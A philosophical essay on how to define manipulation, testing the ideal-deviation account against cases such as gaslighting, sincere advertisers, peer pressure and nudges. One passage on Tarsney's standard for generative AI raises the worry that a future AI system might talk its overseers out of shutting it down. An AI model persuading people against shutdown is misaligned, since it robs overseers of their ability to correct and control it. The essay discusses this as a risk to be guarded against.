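I think most defenders of using the target's ideals would want to say that she can be wrong about whether a belief meets them. However, this makes her opinion matter much less than it seemed to. If her standard is that she should believe what is true, then whether a new belief meets it depends on whether the belief is true, not on whether she thinks it is. So for beliefs, and for anyone with ordinary standards, the target's ideals and an objective standard give the same answer.

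The two readings still give different results for people with unusual standards. Imagine a man who thinks that loyal members of his party should pay no attention to evidence against its leader, an attitude that isn't rare. His sister shows him bank records which prove that the leader took bribes, and he can't get them out of his mind. She has moved him away from both his opinion of the leader and his standard for forming opinions, so on the target's reading she has manipulated him. On the same reading, a colleague who hides the records from him has not manipulated him. Perhaps the sister was pushy and should have respected his wish not to look, but it is very hard to believe that she is the manipulator and the colleague isn't.

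A further objection to the thesis concerns lies that change nothing. Suppose a dealer tells a customer that a car has had only one owner. He knows this is false, but she already believes it because she read it in the advertisement. From her point of view, the lie moves her no further from the ideal, so on the target's reading the dealer has not manipulated her, even though he lied. This objection seems less damaging. The customer's beliefs haven't changed, so a definition of *being manipulated* could give the same answer on any of the readings. And if acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from what one takes to be her ideal, the dealer has done that too, since he assumes that she wants to know how many owners the car has had.

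### When the influence reaches the ideals

Using the target's ideals as the standard works worst in the cases people most want to call manipulation. *Manipulation and Influence* describes a husband, Joe, who steadily wears down his wife Karen's opinion of herself. When she says she may get a promotion, he tells her that her supervisor probably just finds her attractive. When she wants to go out with her friends, he says they talk about her behind her back.

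In an extension of the case that is not in the thesis, Joe also denies conversations that really took place, until Karen concludes that she ought not to rely on her memory. This is gaslighting, which means making a person doubt her own judgement. One evening she clearly remembers that he promised to collect their son. He says only, "Are you sure?", and she stops trusting the memory. He has brought her closer to her own view of how much she should trust herself, so if the target's ideals are the standard, he hasn't manipulated her that evening. A friend who half convinces her that her memory is fine has moved her further from that view.

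A defender can point out that Karen also wants her beliefs to be true. That helps when Joe tells her something false, but not much when he asks a question and her own doubts lead her to distrust her memory. To cover that case, the defender has to say how much trust Karen's memory deserves, and the answer doesn't depend on what Karen thinks.

An influencer can also change the target's ideals first and then satisfy them. In another of the thesis's cases, an example of conditioning, a school in a totalitarian state makes its pupils recite nationalist slogans, and a boy called Smith grows up proud of his nation and eager to support the party. Suppose the slogans also taught him how a good citizen ought to feel. Then every rally he attends as an adult, however crude, moves him towards his own ideal. In the extreme cases that philosophers of free will call manipulation, someone reprograms all or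 most of a person's mental states at once, and the victim may have no ideals left that conflict with the programmer's.

The manipulation seems to have happened earlier, when Joe or the school changed the target's ideals. On the target's reading, we must judge that earlier change by one of the target's own ideals too. Karen may have had such an ideal, because before she met Joe she probably thought that people should change their opinion of themselves only for good reasons. But Smith was a small child and may have had no view on how to acquire views.

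### Which moment counts?

One repair is to judge an influence by the ideals the target had before it began. Joe's remarks then count as manipulation because they move Karen away from what she thought about her memory when she met Joe.

The repair depends on deciding when an influence begins. If each evening is a separate influence, and the standard is what Karen thought that morning, the standard lets Joe do as he likes from about the third year on. To rule out what he does, the standard has to be what she thought before the marriage. But people change a great deal in a long marriage, mostly for ordinary reasons, and it would be strange to judge everything a husband says to a woman of fifty by what she thought at twenty-five.

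It also condemns changes that people are glad of. The woman by the river has a concern about flooding of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she thinks it should be 6. Suppose she thinks so because her parents taught her that a careful householder always expects the worst. Over several months, a friend persuades her that she needn't live like that. Her ideal drops to 3, and so does her concern, and she feels much better. The change is a deviation by her old ideal, because her concern has gone from 1 point away to 3, but it has also closed a 2-point gap between her concern and her new ideal.

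Her new ideal gives the right answer about the friend, but it gives the same answer about anyone else who produces the same change. Suppose a builder with houses to sell on the same bank had made fun of worriers in front of her until she was ashamed of worrying. Her concern would again go from 5 to 3 and her ideal from 6 to 3. Both the friend and the builder manipulated her if we judge by her old ideal, and neither did if we judge by her new one. They differ in how they changed her ideal, and we can't capture that difference by choosing which date's ideal to use.

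The same problem affects a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to discuss autonomy. A teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that makes her better at reflecting critically on herself. She will probably finish it with different standards. The class itself may have been entirely honest, but if she is judged by the standards she held on the first day, its effect on those standards also counts as a deviation.

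Sometimes the target's earlier ideals do seem to be the right standard. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Judged by what she wanted when she decided, he is moving her desires back to where they should be, so he isn't manipulating them. But the encyclopedia treats his tactic as manipulation that may be justified, and suggests that it would still have been better to find another way. If Irving used a guilt trip, for instance, he may have helped her keep her resolution by making her feel guiltier than she herself thinks right. So even by Tonya's earlier ideals, his tactic can count as manipulating her emotions but not her desires.

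### Asking what she would endorse

The other repair is to ask what the target would think if she were better placed to judge. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, develops such a standard for what AI systems say to people. It is the most developed version of the idealised-target view in this debate. However, it is meant to support rules for AI stricter than those people apply to each other, so it isn't an analysis of the ordinary word "manipulation".

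Tarsney calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to do the same to her beliefs about that question. A person is in semi-ideal conditions if

- someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to the question or choice, and
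- she has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

For beliefs, the distance works much as it did for the woman by the river. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a treatment works, and after reading everything and thinking it over he would put the chance at 70 per cent. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move him further from 70. One that tends to lower his estimate to 40 is therefore deceptive, and so is one that tends to raise it to 95, because he is then 25 points off instead of 20. One that tends to raise it to 80 is not deceptive. Choices don't have distances in the same way, so Tarsney uses the target's ranking of them. Suppose the man would have refused the treatment, and a statement tends to make him accept it. The statement is manipulative if, from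 the semi-ideal position, he would rank accepting below refusing.

The question is what the target, in semi-ideal conditions, would endorse *for himself as he is*, not what he would do in those conditions. A man who has read everything has no reason to get a second opinion, but he may well think that his less informed self should get one. Tarsney takes this point from "ideal advisor" theories in moral philosophy, which hold that a person ought to do what an idealised version of her would advise her actual self to do.

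Tarsney considers an objective standard and rejects it because it could permit, or even require, a system to mislead people for their own good. The system might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to preserve people's justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the benefits of exercise to people who are too lazy to exercise. To distinguish benevolent from malicious deception, someone would have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. Tarsney expects that in practice developers or regulators would decide.

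This is also why the conditions are only *semi*-ideal. The person has seen the public records, but she doesn't know everything and may have drawn the wrong conclusions. Nobody assumes that she reasons well or has unlimited time. Tarsney wants conditions that we could actually create, or come close to creating, to find out what people think. Even so, testing a single AI model directly would take thousands of hours of human work.

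### How much should one idealise?

These modest conditions don't help much with the three difficult targets. Karen needs to know what Joe said in the kitchen last Tuesday, which she can't find on the public internet. Even with a recording and a week to think about it, she might still side with her husband, because she has learned to distrust her own judgement. The party loyalist has all the bank records and plenty of time, but he may still decide that loyal members should ignore them. If he does, and his sister's evidence shakes his belief in the leader, that change is still a deviation from his ideals. Smith can read every history of his country and remain devoted to the party.

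The limit to public information also matters for the people who oversee AI systems. Tarsney mentions the worry that a future system might talk people out of shutting it down at a crucial moment. The information most relevant to that decision could be in the developer's private test results, which semi-ideal conditions, taken literally, don't include. For such cases, the definition would need to include at least the records the overseers can access.

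One could idealise the targets further by giving Karen the private facts as well as the public ones, repairing her confidence in her own judgement, and requiring the loyalist to reason well. This improves the verdicts, but each step relies on a judgement that the target might reject. The loyalist, for example, thinks he is being loyal, not reasoning badly, so correcting his reasoning in the idealised version means deciding that he is wrong about how to form beliefs.

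With enough idealisation, the target's reading becomes the objective reading for beliefs. A woman who knows all the facts and makes no mistakes believes what is true, so asking what she would believe amounts to asking what is true. The two readings don't obviously merge for desires, or for the part of an emotion that depends on what a person cares about. Two fully informed women could live in identical houses by the same river, and one could reasonably dread a flood more because her late husband built her house. An idealised standard can allow for that difference.

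Smith is the hard case because he may have made no mistake about any fact. The rally counts as manipulation only if the idealised Smith would lose the devotion that his school gave him, and to decide that, we have to say which of his values are really his own. We could choose the values he would have had without the school, but those are hard to know, since any other school would have shaped him too. If we choose the good values instead, we are using an objective standard.

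Tarsney's position is probably the most reasonable one for rules about AI, where a standard that lets developers decide what people ought to think is a serious danger. But even semi-ideal conditions don't entirely avoid this danger, because someone has to decide which information is relevant and how much time is enough. As Noggle pointed out, there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant.

### What people call manipulative

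If ordinary people judged manipulation by the target's own ideals, that would be some evidence for the reading despite these problems. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) came closest to testing whether they do, in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked each to imagine being the target of an influence. In one scenario, another person sways the respondent's vote against the mayor. In the other, a smartphone app recommended by a local health centre gets the respondent to eat more healthily.

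Each respondent read one version of one scenario. The versions differed in the source of the influence and in whether it came with reasons. The app, for example, either sent text messages with reasons for eating well or flashed subliminal images of healthy food. The person who influenced the vote was either a close friend who shared the respondent's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview the respondent didn't know. Respondents then rated from 1 to 100 how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was. After excluding people who had misperceived the version they read, the researchers analysed 403 answers about voting and 428 about eating.

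People found an influence less manipulative when it came with reasons and when it came from a source with a shared outlook. In the voting scenario, the regression coefficients for the "manipulative" ratings were −9.1 for reasons and −7.7 for a shared outlook. In the eating scenario, they were −11 and −8.9. A follow-up on voting, with 382 respondents, tested a shared worldview separately from familiarity. The coefficient was −6.3 for a shared worldview and −2.7 for familiarity, and the familiarity result was borderline statistically significant.

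None of this tests the target's reading directly. In the voting scenario, the researchers varied who the influencer was and whether he gave reasons, but not whether voting against the mayor fitted what the respondent wanted or thought right. People may trust a like-minded friend to lead them towards their own ideals, but they may equally assume that he is sincere, which would fit the influencer's reading.

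The eating scenario comes closer, but it changes two things at once. The respondents who trusted the health centre read that they were "health nuts" who used it regularly, while the others read that they had never used it. So there is no way to tell whether the trusted app seemed less manipulative because respondents trusted it or because it pushed them towards something they already cared about.

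One result from that scenario counts slightly against the target's reading. People found subliminal images from a trusted source somewhat more welcome than reasons from an unknown one, but they did not find the images less manipulative. Perhaps people can welcome an influence because it serves their aims and still think it manipulative because of how it works. To test this, a study would have to hold the source and technique constant and vary only whether the influence led people towards their own aims or away from them.

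## Could the standard be objective?

Karen and the party loyalist are problems for the target's reading because a person's own ideals can be mistaken. The objective reading avoids this problem. Joe manipulates Karen if he makes her trust her memory less than it deserves, whatever she has come to think of it. The sister who shows the loyalist genuine bank records does not manipulate him. Sincerity doesn't excuse an influencer on this reading either, since he can believe his message and be wrong.

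### Making deliberation worse

Jason Hanna proposed an objective standard in a 2015 paper on libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people towards better decisions without forcing them. Hanna defines manipulation, or at least some of it, as the intentional use of nonrational means of influence that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse", a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The influencer must use these means intentionally, but whether they worsen the target's deliberation is a question of fact, and the influencer may be wrong about it.

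Gillian Brock's sincere advertiser believes what his images of youth and sex appeal suggest about the car. He chose the images on purpose, and they don't work by giving anyone a reason. Viewers who had been comparing prices and boot space now give weight to something the car can't do for them. On Hanna's definition, he manipulates them despite his sincerity. Of the two sincere racists, only the one who tells lurid stories uses nonrational means, so Hanna's definition also distinguishes between them, which Noggle's account couldn't do.

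Hanna's definition is about deliberation, not about the choice that results from it. A standard example of a nudge shows the difference. According to the encyclopedia, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. Suppose a surgeon mentions only the survival rate because she thinks the operation is best for her patient, and she is right. He chooses well, but his deliberation is probably worse than if he had heard both figures, since he would then have noticed that they describe the same risk. It is hard to see how it is worse than if he had heard only the death rate. So we need a baseline to judge whether his deliberation has become worse, and the medical facts don't provide one.

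Under an objective standard, someone has to judge when deliberation has gone wrong, and it is easy to conclude that it has whenever other people choose something we wouldn't have chosen. Keeping deliberation and choice apart also guards against this mistake. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. The encyclopedia reports an objection from Sarah Skwire, who suggests that they do so because customers make choices that Akerlof and Shiller consider irrational. She sees this as contempt for the decisions of people poorer than the two economists. A man who takes out an expensive loan may have thought it through and need the money by Friday.

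Cass Sunstein's definition also leaves out the influencer's beliefs. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising clearly qualifies, a warning about deer on the road clearly doesn't, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is a borderline case. Sunstein leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose. He thinks the problem arises when people can *justly* complain that they had no fair chance to decide for themselves, so feeling betrayed isn't enough.

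The two definitions can give different results when an influence bypasses deliberation but improves it. In one of Sunstein's opening cases, a government requires frightening pictures of sick people on cigarette packets. If the pictures make smokers give proper weight to a risk they had been ignoring, their deliberation has improved, and on Hanna's definition nobody has manipulated them. On Sunstein's definition, the pictures could still be somewhat manipulative if they frighten smokers without getting them to think.

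This puts Hanna closer to the ideal-deviation account, on which what matters is the direction in which the influence pushes someone. Sunstein comes near it in a footnote about compulsory labels on genetically modified food. He writes that opponents of the labels can plausibly call them manipulative because they stir up concern "where there is no objective reason for that concern". A seller can do something similar by making a real feature of a product seem far more important than it is. The information is true in both cases, and the complaint is that it matters less than people are led to think.

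### The honest mistake and the accidental truth

If the influencer's beliefs don't matter, honest people can count as manipulators. *Manipulation and Influence* gives the example of scholars who taught that health depends on a balance of four humours. They were wrong, though they presumably had good reason to believe it. If the ideal for beliefs is simply truth, their lessons moved apprentices away from it, so even the honest teachers were manipulators. The thesis also points out that because the world's faiths contradict each other, at least some sincere believers must be spreading falsehoods. It describes classing them with abusive husbands as hyperbolic or absurd.

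Hanna can answer that a teacher who explains a theory isn't using nonrational means. But if a false statement made in good faith is a rational means of influence, it is hard to see why a lie isn't, because the listener hears the same words and reasons from them in the same way. The definition would then exclude liars. Hanna may not mind, since the definition is only meant to cover at least some types of manipulation, but Noggle started from lying as the clearest type.

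In any case, the problem of honest mistakes returns when the influencer uses plainly nonrational means. Suppose a mother sees her small daughter reaching for some red berries that she believes are poisonous. The child is too young to understand an explanation, so her mother tells her a gruesome story about a girl who ate them. The berries are harmless. The child is now afraid of something safe, and her mother chose the story for its power to frighten her, so on Hanna's definition the mother has manipulated her. If the berries had been poisonous, the same story would not have been manipulation. The mother does, knows and intends the same things either way, so it seems strange to call her manipulative in one case and not the other.

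The next day the girl's brother tells her the same story about a different bush, because he wants all the berries for himself. He thinks these berries are harmless, but they are poisonous. His sister ends up with exactly the fear they warrant. If the facts set the standard, he has moved her closer to the ideal and so hasn't manipulated her, even though he was trying to cheat her.

Defenders of the objective reading can say that the boy tried to manipulate his sister and failed. *Manipulation and Influence* suggests much the same about someone who means to offer bad reasons but accidentally offers good ones. Similarly, a man who walks off with an umbrella he believes is a stranger's, when it is his own, has tried to steal but has not stolen anything. The boy, too, seems to have tried and failed. But he was trying to make his sister more afraid than *he* thought she should be, so the influencer's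 view is still the standard for attempts, and Noggle was defining only attempts.

### What does the manipulator have to intend?

There are two main ways to avoid calling honest people manipulators. One is Hanna's, which requires the influencer to intend the means but not necessarily the bad effect. This clears people who weren't trying to influence anyone. In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) imagines that a maid accidentally leaves Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, which leads Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful. Iago gave him the same false belief in the play, but nobody would say the maid manipulated him. The requirement also clears the teachers of the humours, if teaching is a rational means. It still counts the sincere advertiser as a manipulator, as critics of the influencer's reading want. It doesn't clear the mother, because she told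 the gruesome story on purpose.

On Renzo's account, a manipulator must *intentionally* create a mismatch between what someone seems to have reason to do and what she really has reason to do. In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint, and Al has manipulated her. In a variant, Al has good evidence for the bomb, believes in it himself, and persuades Bianca in good faith. Renzo does not count this as manipulation, although Bianca ends up with the same false belief and could not tell the two situations apart.

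On this view, the mother doesn't manipulate her daughter, because she meant her daughter's fear to match the danger. The sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate viewers either, because he thinks he is telling them something true about the car. So an objective standard doesn't by itself overturn Noggle's verdict on sincere influencers. The critics must also claim that someone can manipulate people without intending to make their thinking worse, which an objectivist like Renzo can reject.

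Marcia Baron suggests a requirement that falls between Hanna's and Renzo's. In a passage quoted by the encyclopedia, she says that a manipulator may intend only to get someone to do what he wants, while being reckless about how he does it. Added to an objective standard, this requirement would clear the mother if she had looked the berries up in a good guidebook that happened to be wrong, but not an advertiser who never asked himself whether cars make people attractive. Most people would probably judge the two in roughly this way. But the facts about berries and cars would no longer be enough to identify a manipulator, because recklessness depends on what the influencer had reason to suspect.

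The other way is to apply the objective standard only to *being manipulated*, and to judge the influencer's conduct by his own beliefs. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates the two and holds that someone can be manipulated without anyone intending it. On this view the mother has not acted manipulatively, though her daughter has been manipulated. The brother has acted manipulatively, though his target has not been manipulated. This seems right about what each of them is guilty of. It also lets critics say that the advertiser's viewers have been manipulated, but they have to drop the charge against the advertiser.

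The view needs some limit. Otherwise Othello would count as manipulated because of the maid's carelessness, and so would every apprentice who learned about the humours. One could borrow the limit from Hanna and say that a person has been manipulated only if someone purposely used nonrational means on her and those means left her further from the objective ideal. The apprentices would then merely be misinformed. The child who fears harmless berries would still count as manipulated, which may sound harsh, but this would no longer imply that her mother did anything wrong.

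### Is there anything to be objective about?

Noggle has a more basic doubt about the objective reading: whether anyone can say what the objective ideals are. He notes that we have no procedure for deciding what is relevant, and he links this to what artificial intelligence researchers called the frame problem, which is roughly how a reasoning system can pick out the few facts that matter to its task without first going through everything it knows. He thinks it is unclear whether there is an objective standard for emotions at all.

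The lack of a procedure for finding the right answer shows only that the answer can be hard to find. Doctors have no procedure that gets every diagnosis right, but a patient with stomach pains either has appendicitis or doesn't. This doubt matters more to someone who has to follow a rule against manipulation than to someone who only wants to know what manipulation is. A separate and more serious doubt is that there may be no right answer. How serious that is depends on the ideal.

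An objective standard raises the fewest worries when the ideal is truth. Whether berries are poisonous doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, although persuasion is also full of claims like "this is a good school", which are less clearly true or false. An objective standard for desires raises fairly few worries too. Whether a patient's wish for a drink fits his own beliefs about what he has reason to do is a fact about him, which both he and his therapist can get wrong.

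Relevance is harder, as a case from Breakey (2023) shows. Anna is trying to convince Bob of something she believes is true. She deliberately leaves out some true facts that she expects would mislead him, and gives him only accurate and relevant reasons. Breakey argues that this is still a kind of manipulation. If her conclusion is true, she has moved Bob closer to the ideal of truth, but whether she has moved him away from the ideal of relevance depends on what relevance is. She has withheld relevant facts if a fact is relevant whenever it is evidence for or against the conclusion, but not if it is relevant only when attending to it would help Bob get the right answer. Both definitions are objective, in that neither depends on what Anna or Bob thinks is relevant, but someone has to choose between them before we can judge Anna by an objective standard.

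The ideal that emotions should be fitting is the hardest to make objective, but some cases are clear. *Manipulation and Influence* contrasts a person terrified of every spider, however small, with one who finds a deadly spider in his bed. Fear fits what is truly dangerous, so it fits only the second case. The thesis concludes that fittingness works in practice much like truth.

But the facts about danger settle only whether some fear is fitting, not how much. A hydrologist might tell the woman by the river that her house has a 1 in 50 chance of flooding in any given year. No measurement can show that her concern should be an 8 rather than a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. How much she should worry also depends on what she would lose and how much worry is worth having about a danger she can do little to prevent.

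An objectivist could say that a range of levels of concern is fitting, perhaps anything from 6 to 9. If the woman is at 5 and her neighbour talks her down to 4, he moves her further below the range, which is still a deviation whatever he believes. But no move within the range counts as a deviation. Suppose she is at 6, and a man who sells flood barriers frightens her up to 9 to get an order, though he thinks 6 is enough. Her concern was fitting before and is fitting now, so by this standard he hasn't manipulated her. Most people would say he had, and much everyday pressure is probably of this kind.

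Moral judgements can also get mixed into judgements about whether an emotion is fitting. *Manipulation and Influence* notes that amusement may be a fitting response to a sexist joke even if it is wrong to be amused. Anyone who applies an objective standard has to separate the two judgements, which is much harder with guilt or indignation because whether those emotions fit depends on whether somebody has done wrong.

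### Which reasons?

One could try to define manipulation in terms of reasons instead of a list of ideals. In Renzo's 2025 account, as the encyclopedia reports it, manipulating people means intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters because people can be manipulated into doing the right thing. In an example from Renzo's earlier paper, someone persuades a colleague to support anti-discrimination policies, but the colleague does so only to impress the boss.

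Renzo argues that manipulators use their targets' reasoning rather than bypass it. Al's plan works because Bianca thinks hard about the evidence and wants to do the right thing, so being more conscientious makes her more likely to kill an innocent man.

According to the encyclopedia, accounts like Renzo's are hard to evaluate until someone specifies which reasons manipulation interferes with, because there are many notions of reason, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones. The relevant reasons can't be subjective, if subjective reasons are the ones a person has in light of what she believes. Bianca believes that Clint is about to kill a crowd of people, so she has excellent subjective reasons to shoot him, and she responds to them perfectly. Al would then not have interfered with her response to her reasons at all. Renzo's 2021 paper assumes that Bianca still has reason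 not to harm Clint, even though she can't know this, so his standard is objective on questions of fact.

Renzo's position on values is less clear. The 2021 paper deals only with manipulators who leave the target's goals and values unchanged and mislead her about what she has reason to do in light of them. He doubts that brainwashing child soldiers, which gives them new values, is the same kind of thing. This suggests that a person's reasons depend partly on her own values. But he also mentions "the values that should guide her conduct", which may not be the values she has.

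In another of Sunstein's examples, a father in a remote town wants his adult daughter to visit. He reminds her of the years he spent raising her, which weren't always fun for him, and adds that he may not live much longer. Suppose she doesn't care about him. If she has a moral reason to visit anyway, the guilt he makes her feel may help her respond to it. If all her reasons come from what she cares about, the guilt leads her to act against them. Whether he is manipulating her could therefore depend on an old dispute in moral philosophy about whether people can have reasons that don't depend on what they want.

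If a person's reasons depend on her desires, nobody can apply an objective standard to her without knowing them. A neighbour could know everything about the river and still not know how much reason the woman has to move away from it.

### If the word has no consistent use

According to the encyclopedia, Anne Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently with regard to whose ideals count. The cases above seem to support her. Most people would call the boy with the berries manipulative because of what he was trying to do, even though his sister's fear turned out to be justified. Many would also call the sincere advertiser manipulative because of what his images do to viewers, even though he means well. The influencer's reading supports only the first judgment, and Hanna's standard supports only the second.

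The usage may be less inconsistent than it looks, if people are talking about an attempt in one case and its effect on the target in the other. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people who call the advertiser manipulative usually mean to criticise him, not just to describe his viewers' state.

If Barnhill is right, counterexamples can't settle the dispute, because ordinary usage supports more than one reading and every reading will conflict with some of it. Neither the honest mother, as a case against Hanna, nor the sincere advertiser, as a case against Noggle, would then be decisive. Noggle half expected this in 1996, when he wrote that readers who don't share his sense of "manipulation" could treat it as a technical term, or treat his account as a recommendation about how to use the word. The choice between readings would then depend on what people want the word for. Someone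 deciding whether to blame a friend has reason to use the influencer's reading. A regulator who wants to protect consumers has reason to use an objective one, because she can study what an advertisement does to people without proving what the advertiser believed.

In later work quoted in the encyclopedia, Barnhill argues that applied ethics can often manage without an agreed definition. On this view, it matters more to find the feature of an influence that made people complain and ask whether that feature is objectionable. People could ask whether it is acceptable to sell cars by associating them with things they don't provide, without settling whether the advertiser is a manipulator. This works well for a case that has already come up, but it is less useful for a rule that tells people not to manipulate anyone. People must decide what such a rule forbids before they can follow it, and a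 salesman who believes in his product will naturally choose the influencer's reading.

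## Which cases of manipulation involve no departure from any ideal?

The sincere racist is a problem for the ideal-deviation account if the influencer's ideals decide what counts as manipulation, and Karen is a problem if the target's do. A defender of the account can answer either case by switching to a different standard. But if one person could manipulate another without moving her away from any ideal, switching wouldn't help, and the case would count against every version of the account.

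Some counterexamples count only against the view that the target's ideals decide what is manipulative. In Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to go on living without God. James shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence, and Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques has followed his own standards throughout, so if the target's ideals decide, James hasn't manipulated him. But if the influencer's ideals decide, James has acted manipulatively as long as he thinks Jacques is wrong to conclude that he should die.

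Klenk offers five cases that might be stronger objections. Klenk directs them at the view that the influencer's ideals decide what counts as manipulation, because Noggle holds that view, but we can test them against all three views.

### Pressure

Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he is bluffing, he is trying to give her a false belief, and any of the readings can explain why this is manipulation. But if he means it, Carola's belief is true, her alarm is fitting, and she eats because she thinks that is better than letting him get hurt. She hasn't departed from any ideal, yet most people consider emotional blackmail like this a standard form of manipulation.

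Mark's threat might count as coercion rather than manipulation. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "emotional blackmail" for milder tactics that are hard to call coercion, such as making it clear that one will sulk or end a friendship.

In Klenk's example of peer pressure, Taylor needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he must join in to keep his place. Noggle's definition requires an attempt to influence someone, so suppose Taylor's housemates tell him that people who don't drink never stay long. If this is true, and Taylor would rather drink than look for another room, his desires fit his own beliefs about what he has most reason to do.

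Noggle's explanation of Hansel's sulking doesn't obviously cover Taylor's housemates, who may only want him to see the downsides of refusing, not to give them too much weight. In his later Mistake Account, Noggle gives the more general answer that manipulative pressure works by making people act against their own better judgement.

Cohen sets out the reasoning behind this answer, which comes from Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*. Suppose one person offers another a reward for doing something, or threatens her with a penalty for refusing. If the reward or penalty is large enough to make complying her best option, she complies rationally, and the other person has bargained with her or coerced her. If it is too small, she ought to refuse. If she complies anyway, she has chosen the worse option, and on Noggle's view this is the only way manipulative pressure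 can succeed.

So Taylor's housemates manipulate him if he thinks he should refuse and find another room, but drinks because he can't face their remarks. This departs from the ideal for desires on every reading, since that ideal always refers to the target's own beliefs. On the influencer's reading, the housemates must also expect him to act against his judgement. The account fits a lot of everyday pressure, such as nagging, which people often give in to while still thinking they shouldn't.

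Cohen doubts that all manipulative pressure works this way, and uses an example from Anne Barnhill. A couple disagree about whether to take the family camping. While they are still discussing it, the husband asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. His wife now judges, correctly, that going camping is better than disappointing them. She has given in to pressure, and most people would say her husband manipulated her, but she hasn't made a mistake.

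Another of Cohen's examples is less convincing. A woman can't bring herself to make a final decision, though everyone can see which option is best for her and that she will choose it in the end. A friend, worried that she will miss her chance, hurries her until she is so anxious and irritated that she shouts out the right choice. A defender of Noggle could say that the friend manipulated her emotions by making her more anxious than the decision warranted, even though she would have made the same choice anyway.

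Cohen also argues that giving in may not be a mistake even when it isn't quite the best option. People who live with others need to be fairly easy to sway, partly because other people often notice things they can't explain at the time. This is true, but Noggle can reply that giving in is a mistake only when the person herself thinks she shouldn't give in.

The camping trip is harder to answer. Noggle could say that it isn't manipulation. In a footnote to the 1996 paper, he set aside cases in which someone changes another person's circumstances rather than her state of mind. He compared them to herding cattle rather than riding a horse, and suggested calling them "maneuvering". The husband has changed his wife's circumstances, because refusing now means disappointing the children. But Mark's threat and the housemates' warning also work by changing the consequences of refusing. If changes like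 these don't count, the account leaves out much of the pressure that Noggle later set out to explain. Cohen adds that the restriction conflicts with ordinary usage, and that Noggle has since discussed nudges, which often work by changing a person's surroundings.

### Justified anger

Klenk also describes a politician who thinks voters are irrational. He makes sexist comments to provoke his opponents, and their angry response puts off undecided voters, as he intended. Klenk argues that the politician isn't trying to give his opponents a faulty emotion, since it is reasonable to be angry about sexist comments.

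Klenk's description leaves room for two replies. First, the politician is trying to influence the undecided voters as well as his opponents. He expects these voters to think less of his opponents for being angry, even though the anger is justified. If he thinks this is unreasonable of the voters, he is manipulating them on the influencer's reading. Second, he may be trying to distract his opponents. If he thinks they should be talking about his record, he is using their anger to draw their attention to something less important, as the rival at the dinner did by getting the chemist to talk about chemistry.

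We can change the case to avoid the second reply. Suppose the opponents know their anger will help him, but they protest anyway because they think nobody should let such comments pass. Suppose also that they are right and he agrees with them. Their anger is then fitting and directed at the right thing, whoever sets the standard. But he has put them in much the same position as the wife in the camping case. They dislike both options, and the better one is the one he wants them to choose. Anyone who thinks the husband manipulated his wife should probably say the same about the politician.

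### Sound arguments

Another of Klenk's politicians finds that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, though she doesn't care about the environment herself.

Gorin describes a similar case, in which a candidate called Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gases. On every other issue she adopts whatever policy is most popular, argues for it persuasively, and wins. Gorin specifies that the popular policies are also the objectively correct ones, so her voters' beliefs about them meet even an objective standard. But most of her voters oppose her policies on emissions, and she can't win if she is open about her main aim. If she keeps that aim quiet, she is withholding something relevant, which is already manipulative on Noggle's account.

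Klenk's politician has no secret programme, but she hides her lack of interest in the environment. Klenk considers the reply that she gets voters to break a rule against acting on insincere influence, and answers that this is close to circular, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make people break a rule against being manipulated. But a defender doesn't need a special rule. If the voters think she cares about the environment, that belief is false, and it matters because a politician who doesn't care may drop the policy once she is in office.

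If the voters know that she would argue for anything popular, and trust her to keep her promise because she wants to win again, she resembles a lawyer who makes a good case for a client. I doubt many people would call her manipulative. The case is therefore a weak objection, because the account can explain why she is manipulating voters who don't know her motive, and she probably isn't manipulating those who do.

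Two cases from Cohen support this. David wants Dina to go to a party because her friend, whom he likes, would then come too. He tells Dina, truthfully, that she would meet useful people there. Cohen thinks David manipulates Dina if he approaches her knowing that she is interested in him, but not if she has asked for his advice. His ulterior motive is the same in both cases, but when he approaches her, she may well wrongly take it as a sign that he likes her.

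### Food at eye level

Klenk's last case is a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that students will choose healthier dishes. He wants them to eat what he thinks is good for them, so he doesn't seem to be leading them astray. Gorin raises the same problem in a note, saying that Noggle overlooks manipulation aimed at behaviour the manipulator believes there are good reasons for.

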